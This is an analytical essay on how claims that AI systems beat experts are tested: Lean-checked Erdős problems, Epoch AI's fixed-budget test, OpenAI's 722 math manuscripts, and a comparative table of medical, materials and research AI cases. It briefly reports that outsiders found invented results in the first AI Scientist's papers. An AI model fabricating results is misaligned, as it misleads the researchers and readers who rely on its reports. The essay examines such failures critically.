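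Human graders can't keep up when AI systems write hundreds of long proofs, so developers increasingly use Lean to check them. In Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the accepted rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in the code is almost certainly true.

A person still has to check that the code states the right theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The proof is then trivial, because every even number n is the sum of n − 1 and 1, both odd. Lean would accept it, but the original conjecture would remain unproven.

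*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project that ran an AI agent on 353 statements in Lean, taken from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. In one of the others, the answer depended on the intended meaning of "density".

Lean also doesn't check whether a paper explains its ideas or credits earlier work. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for every result. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians still objected to the work's academic rigor.

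### Erdős problems: an announcement and a fixed-budget test

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed. The claim of new solutions was refuted within days, although finding forgotten papers that use unfamiliar terms is a useful skill.

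By 2026 AI systems had solved some Erdős problems that really were open, including one about distances between points that many papers had studied. But outsiders knew little about how they did it. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes but not failures. Companies also often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human help, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically compared models on the same problems.

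They designed a test for the research organisation Epoch AI to address these complaints. Bloom chose the open problems on his site that he considered most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 conjectures. Each AI model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checked that the proof was for exactly the same statement and that the model had not added assumptions or changed any definitions.

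Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. The 95% interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup, and reported them separately. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

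| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two problems from the official run were solved every time, so those successes were not lucky. The other three solutions cost more than the official limit of $300. The costs look low only because the table leaves out the failures, including 172 attempts on the other problems. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. A company that announced only the five successes could truthfully say that most cost a few hundred dollars.

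The test may underestimate the models' mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are different tasks. The proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked an earlier result that the proof relied on. Also, no mathematicians worked on the 68 conjectures under the same limits. The models are instead compared with earlier researchers, who had failed to solve the conjectures. Bloom says that most of the conjectures had received a lot of attention.

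The September score was soon out of date as a guide to what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

Another project, First Proof, uses human referees instead of Lean. Its problems came from mathematicians who had already solved them but never published the solutions, so the organisers knew each had an answer. In its second round, they ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing their source. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven problems had at least one submission with a passing grade. That figure combines the best results from all four systems and is not the success rate of any one of them. The referees could also judge novelty, clarity and citations, which Lean can't, but experts would have to do the same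 refereeing for every new system.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also published the number of problems attempted, which its critics had asked for. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put that number at about 4,000 and say that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems in the release, which would be about 234 problems, or about 6% of those attempted.

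The three-hour figure, like the costs in Epoch AI's table, covers only successes. If the average failure used as much computing as the average success, the cost per published result would be about 11 times as high with failures included. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without that list, readers can't tell whether the 4,000 problems were mostly famous or obscure.

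OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Three withdrawals out of 722 can't be used as an error rate, because nobody had checked most of the others by then.

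Some manuscripts rely on others, so an error in one can spread. One contains a claimed proof that no procedure can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions, which is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof uses two other new results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance (0.95³) of holding.

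About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof at the end of November, the same share as in early October. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies by result. One of the most striking results limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the spacing of prime numbers, can lie. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

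A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be right, but the Lean check doesn't cover the written proof that mathematicians were trying to read.

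Outside experts have made limited progress checking the claims without a Lean proof. Most are still unverified, and only a few have been refuted. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant and only one had been checked in Lean. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious.

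One of the manuscripts unchecked in late November was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. He was glad the problem was solved but didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet.

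## What separated the failures from the successes

The table compares the main cases on five questions. Did the right answers come from a source other than the people or programs being compared? Did the builders have to commit to the system's output without seeing those answers? Did outsiders run the test? How soon did anyone learn the truth? Did the claim cover only what was tested?

| Case | Independent standard | Answers withheld | Outsiders ran it | Truth arrived | Claim fits test | Outcome |
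|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology, concordance | No | Partly | Partly | Never measured | No | Never supported |
| CheXNet against radiologists | No | No | No | Never measured | No | Never supported |
| COVID-19 X-ray detectors, 2020 | Unclear | No | No | Available in days | Mostly no | Mostly unsupported |
| MAI-DxO against doctors | Yes | Partly | No | Already known | No | Narrower claim holds |
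| o1 on emergency patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Days to weeks | After revision | Narrower claim holds |
| GNoME's crystals | Partly | Partly | No | Weeks per crystal | No | Disputed |
| The A-Lab's compounds | No | No | No | Two years, in part | After correction | Narrowed, still disputed |
| AI Scientist, scored by its own program | No | No | No | Days, from the code | No | Barely supported |
| AI Scientist-v2 at a workshop | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weeks | Mostly | Narrow claim holds |
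| AI research ideas, rated for novelty | Partly | Yes | No | Months | Partly | Lead disappeared |
| AI co-scientist on phage tails | Yes | Yes | Partly | Already known | Partly | Narrower claim holds |
| GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | No test | No test | No test | Days | No | Refuted |
| AlphaGo against champions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hours | Yes | Held up |
| AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Months | Yes | Held up |
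| AI weather models | Partly | At first no | No | Days | Yes | Held up |
| MASAI breast screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two years | Yes | Held up |
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Days | Yes | Held up |
| GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hours | Yes | Held up |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Partly | Yes | No | Not yet for most | Unclear | Mostly unverified |

These ratings are judgments, and hindsight may have influenced some of them. The column on whether the claim fits the test seems to separate failures from successes best, but that is partly true by definition, because a test can't support a claim that goes beyond it.

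The column on independent standards is more informative. In all nine cases with a clear yes, at least a narrower version of the claim has survived. Of the other ten, only the weather models held up in full. New weather arrives every day, so live use would soon expose serious errors in such models.

Whether researchers collect the true outcomes matters more than how quickly those outcomes become available. A laboratory test could confirm a COVID-19 infection within days, yet many research groups trained detectors on public images whose labels nobody could verify. MASAI's researchers waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. The table leaves out sample size. The emergency comparison with o1 does well on nearly all of the table's questions, but it included only two doctors.

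### Skill, commercial pressure and peer review

Google DeepMind built both AlphaFold 2 and GNoME, so the developer's skill can't explain the different outcomes. The teams were different, and skill with proteins may not carry over to crystals, but GNoME's weak point was describing calculated crystals as known materials, not its engineering. AlphaFold 2's developers entered a contest in which other people chose the proteins and held the answers, while GNoME's developers designed their own test. OpenAI's record in 2025 was just as mixed, with a gold-medal score at the Olympiad and the mistaken announcement about Erdős problems.

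The A-Lab is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* lists two of the company's researchers among its 16 authors, and 404 Media reported that Google promoted the work but did not run the experiment.

Commercial pressure is a better explanation for Watson. IBM was selling the product while its own staff criticised the studies behind it. According to Advisory Board, the internal slides quoted a doctor at a Florida hospital that used Watson, who said the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and couldn't use it in most cases. But CheXNet came from a university and the A-Lab from a public laboratory. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) names the A-Lab's co-leader, Gerbrand Ceder, as chief science officer of a company that builds such laboratories. The company was founded in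 2024, after the original A-Lab article, so his role there is poor evidence that money shaped the article's claims.

Companies also built nearly all the systems in the table whose claims held up. MASAI tested Transpara, a commercial product made by ScreenPoint Medical. The company's announcement, relayed by Femtech Insider, repeats the unproven claim of a 12% reduction in interval cancers. ScreenPoint had good reason to exaggerate, but the trial was sound because public and charitable bodies funded it and later diagnoses were used to check the results. Commercial pressure probably distorts results most when the seller also controls the test.

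Enthusiasm can have a similar effect even when nothing is being sold. A project by Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed more than 100 materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. In a 2025 news feature in Nature, the chemist Berend Smit said the materials wouldn't work, and he thought excitement about the AI tool had left the researchers "a little bit blinded to the reality".

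Weak peer review is one reason journals and conferences published bad claims. Nature published both the GNoME and A-Lab articles after review. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe four political science papers in top journals reporting that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had data leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression. They also say that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so reviewers would have had to check the code and data.

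Reviewers miss errors in sound papers too. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a Stanford-led study in which an AI tool counted an average of 5.9 objective errors per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. The tool may have been wrong about some of them, but if errors are anywhere near that common in accepted papers, weak review can't explain why some claims later failed and others didn't.

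### The view that the failures were lapses

On one view, these failures were ordinary mistakes that researchers already know how to catch. The best evidence for this is Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey of data leakage, which gathered 22 publications reporting leakage in their own fields, affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 publications and 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

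Twenty of the 41 publications state how many papers they examined. Together, these 20 found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. Excluding a review of legal research, which accounts for 156 of the 560, the share is 48%. The rate ranged from 15% in a review of brain imaging to 100% in two small reviews.

Many of the errors are simple. One program for predicting high blood pressure received a list of the patient's blood-pressure drugs. Another study put images of the same patient in both the training and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include testing on cases that don't represent the population in the claim, so they also count the pneumonia models that did worse at other hospitals. External validation is designed to catch that kind of failure.

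Kapoor and Narayanan say leakage is so common because, in most research, the people building the model have the whole dataset from the start. In a modelling competition, an impartial organiser withholds the test answers until the end. Their explanation matches the table's column on withheld answers. They propose a 21-question form on which researchers must explain why their test is free of leakage.

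Better tests are also practical. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* compared an AI program with 26 radiologists on 300 X-rays that were new to the program. All the radiologists had recently passed the real examination, but on average they passed only four of the study's ten mock versions. Without their results, readers would have misjudged how hard the test was.

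Most imaging programs also lose only a little accuracy in external tests. Among the 77 studies in *Radiology artificial intelligence* that allowed a direct comparison, performance was 6% lower on average in external tests than in internal ones. Sixty of the 77 reported a drop of 10% or less, though the largest drop was 44%. The large drops in well-known cases are therefore not typical, at least among studies that published both results.

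The COVID-19 detectors fit this view best, since testing them against confirmed diagnoses and on images from a new hospital would have exposed most of the problems. Watson for Oncology fits it poorly, because even a flawless concordance study couldn't have shown it was better than doctors.

### The view that experts can't certify better-than-expert work

A more pessimistic view is that the failures cluster in fields where expert judgment is the only standard, and that nobody can reliably show that a system is better than experts in those fields. Suppose a panel of specialists supplies the answers for 100 cases and gets 90 right. A perfect system disagrees with the panel on the other 10, so it scores 90%. A colleague with the same training as the panel answers correctly in 88 of the 90 cases the panel got right and in two of the 10 it got wrong, and repeats the panel's mistake in the remaining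 eight. The colleague's true accuracy is 90%, but the eight shared mistakes count as correct, so the colleague scores 96% and beats the perfect system. Adding more cases doesn't help, and neither does adding more specialists who share the same mistaken belief.

Suwanvecho and colleagues acknowledge in their study of Watson that agreement studies lack a good standard. They add that doctors' decisions are "not always optimal", which is part of the reason for building such a system. But if doctors make enough mistakes for Watson to be worth buying, agreement with them is a doubtful measure of its performance.

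The panel's notes show that its grades depended on different kinds of judgment. In one lung cancer case, the panel preferred Watson's drug because it was more affordable than the hospital's. In another, it rejected Watson's chemotherapy as too toxic for a 75-year-old. Survival records could help show whether the chemotherapy was too toxic, but not how much price should count.

If a panel can't show that a system is better than experts, a low score from the same panel is also weak evidence that the system is worse. This limits what critics can conclude from Watson's defeat at Bumrungrad and from the rejection of the papers that AI agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues.

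The argument is too pessimistic about fields where an outside result eventually becomes available. Radiologists' opinions were once the usual standard for mammography programs, but the MASAI trial counted later cancers. Si and colleagues moved from rating proposals to rating finished projects, although experts still did the rating. In chemistry, neutron measurements could settle some of the disputes about order in the A-Lab's compounds. In these cases, showing superiority is slow and expensive but possible. The argument is strongest for judgments that may never be clearly confirmed or refuted, such as whether a research question deserved years of work.

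### The view that critics judged old versions or claims nobody made

Several developers say critics tested an outdated system or attacked claims the developers never made. In a 2018 reply to STAT, quoted by Morris, IBM said the report was out of date and ignored 11 software releases. In Nature's feature, Ceder says the A-Lab "made the compounds that it claimed it made", and that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author on the GNoME paper who has since left to found a company, accepts that many of its ordered crystals will turn out to be disordered, and says the tool is meant to point chemists to compounds worth investigating. A Google DeepMind spokesperson added that GNoME's structures had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds.

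The claim that Watson was better than doctors came from the press, not from IBM's launch announcement. Outsiders found invented results in the first AI Scientist's papers, but that finding doesn't apply to the agents of 2026. Dismissing a current system because of an old failure requires repeating the test on that system.

The defence is weaker where the original wording is on record. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote of "stable materials known to humanity", but the company, replying to critics through 404 Media, called them "candidate materials". The critics mostly accept the narrower phrase. Jonathan Godwin, who worked at DeepMind until 2022, told Nature it was "pretty implausible" to claim 2.2 million new materials when nobody had synthesised them. The A-Lab team put "novel" in its paper's title and removed the word only in the correction.

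The Bumrungrad study partly tests IBM's point about updates. The hospital's review board approved the study in January 2019, after the 11 releases, and staff apparently ran the cases through Watson after the approval. Watson's advice still did worse than the doctors' decisions.

In another defence of Watson Health, reported by MassDevice, IBM's John Kelly pointed to a program that matches patients with clinical trials, one that looks for treatable mutations, and Watson for Oncology's high concordance at Manipal. Those two programs may well be useful, but their results aren't evidence about Watson for Oncology, and critics had already described the weaknesses of the concordance figure.

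By the time critics publish, the developer has usually released a newer version, so it can nearly always object that they tested an old one. This objection becomes convincing when outsiders run the same test on the new version and it passes.

### The failures nobody could check

All of these views rely on known failures, which include only those that someone was able to check. Suppose developers make 100 claims in an easily checked field, where 20 are false and outsiders catch 90% of the false ones. They make another 100 in a field that is hard to check, where 40 are false and outsiders catch 20% of those.

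| | Easily checked field | Hard field |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 100 |
| False claims | 20 | 40 |
| Known failures | 18 | 8 |
| False claims nobody has caught | 2 | 32 |
| Claims still standing | 82 | 92 |
| Share of standing claims that are false | 2% | 35% |

The hard-to-check field has twice as many false claims as the easily checked one, but only 8 known failures against 18. Counting known failures would therefore make the easily checked field look more than twice as unreliable. The claims not known to have failed are also much less reliable in the hard-to-check field, where about one in three of them is false.

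Dividing the number of known failures by the share caught gives the right totals, 18 / 0.9 = 20 and 8 / 0.2 = 40. In reality, nobody knows what share of false claims outsiders catch in medicine, chemistry or AI research, so a count of known failures can't be corrected this way.

The share of flawed claims that get caught also depends on how open the developers are. Critics had the material they needed because the A-Lab team published its X-ray patterns, Google DeepMind published a list of crystals, and outsiders could run the AI Scientist. Much of what is known about Watson's faults comes from slides that IBM never meant to publish. A company that releases nothing may have a cleaner record only because nobody can check its work.

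The view that these failures were lapses looks stronger than it is because of how the failures came to light. Critics found them using known methods, so the record leaves out any failure that those methods couldn't detect.

Kapoor and Narayanan call the count in their leakage survey a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews they used covered only the text of papers, not the code. But researchers are more likely to review a field they already distrust, so the 55% may overstate how common leakage is in machine-learning research as a whole. The table of cases isn't representative either, because it contains well-known failures and successes rather than a random sample of claims.

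### What evidence would decide between the views

A fair comparison would start with claims chosen before anyone knew whether they were true, such as a random sample of the superhuman claims announced in one year. The testers would record each claim's exact wording and the system version it described. They would include claims from fields with an outside standard and from fields that depend on expert opinion.

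If the failures come mostly from lapses in method, claims that pass a good checklist should hold up in later tests about equally often whether or not the field has an outside standard for judging answers. If expert judgment is the obstacle, careful methods should help much less in fields without such a standard. In that case, two panels grading the same answers, without knowing which came from the system and which from the experts, should often disagree about which did better. Researchers could test this with Watson by giving the 147 pairs of differing treatments from Bumrungrad to a panel at another hospital.

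If the complaint about old versions and invented claims is right, current systems should pass when outsiders test exactly what the developers announced. For GNoME, chemists could draw 100 entries at random and try to make them. If 50 formed as predicted, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate across the whole list would be about 40% to 60%.

Two teams working separately could also estimate how many false claims go undetected. Suppose both check the same set of claims. The first finds 10 false ones, the second finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team caught four of the first team's 10, which suggests that it catches about 40% of false claims. Its eight would then be about 40% of the total, which gives an estimate of 20. The teams found 14 between them, so they missed about six. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same obvious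 errors.

A 2026 audit of machine-learning papers used part of this design. According to Qazinform, researchers at SAI Labs took 168 papers accepted for oral presentation at ICML, a leading conference, and had AI agents rerun the experiments where possible. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, only eight had more than 80% of their claims reproduced. The researchers didn't choose papers for looking suspicious, which reduces the selection problem. But an agent can fail to reproduce a correct result because materials are missing or because it makes a mistake, so the number of wrong claims will be unknown until people check a sample of the failures by hand.
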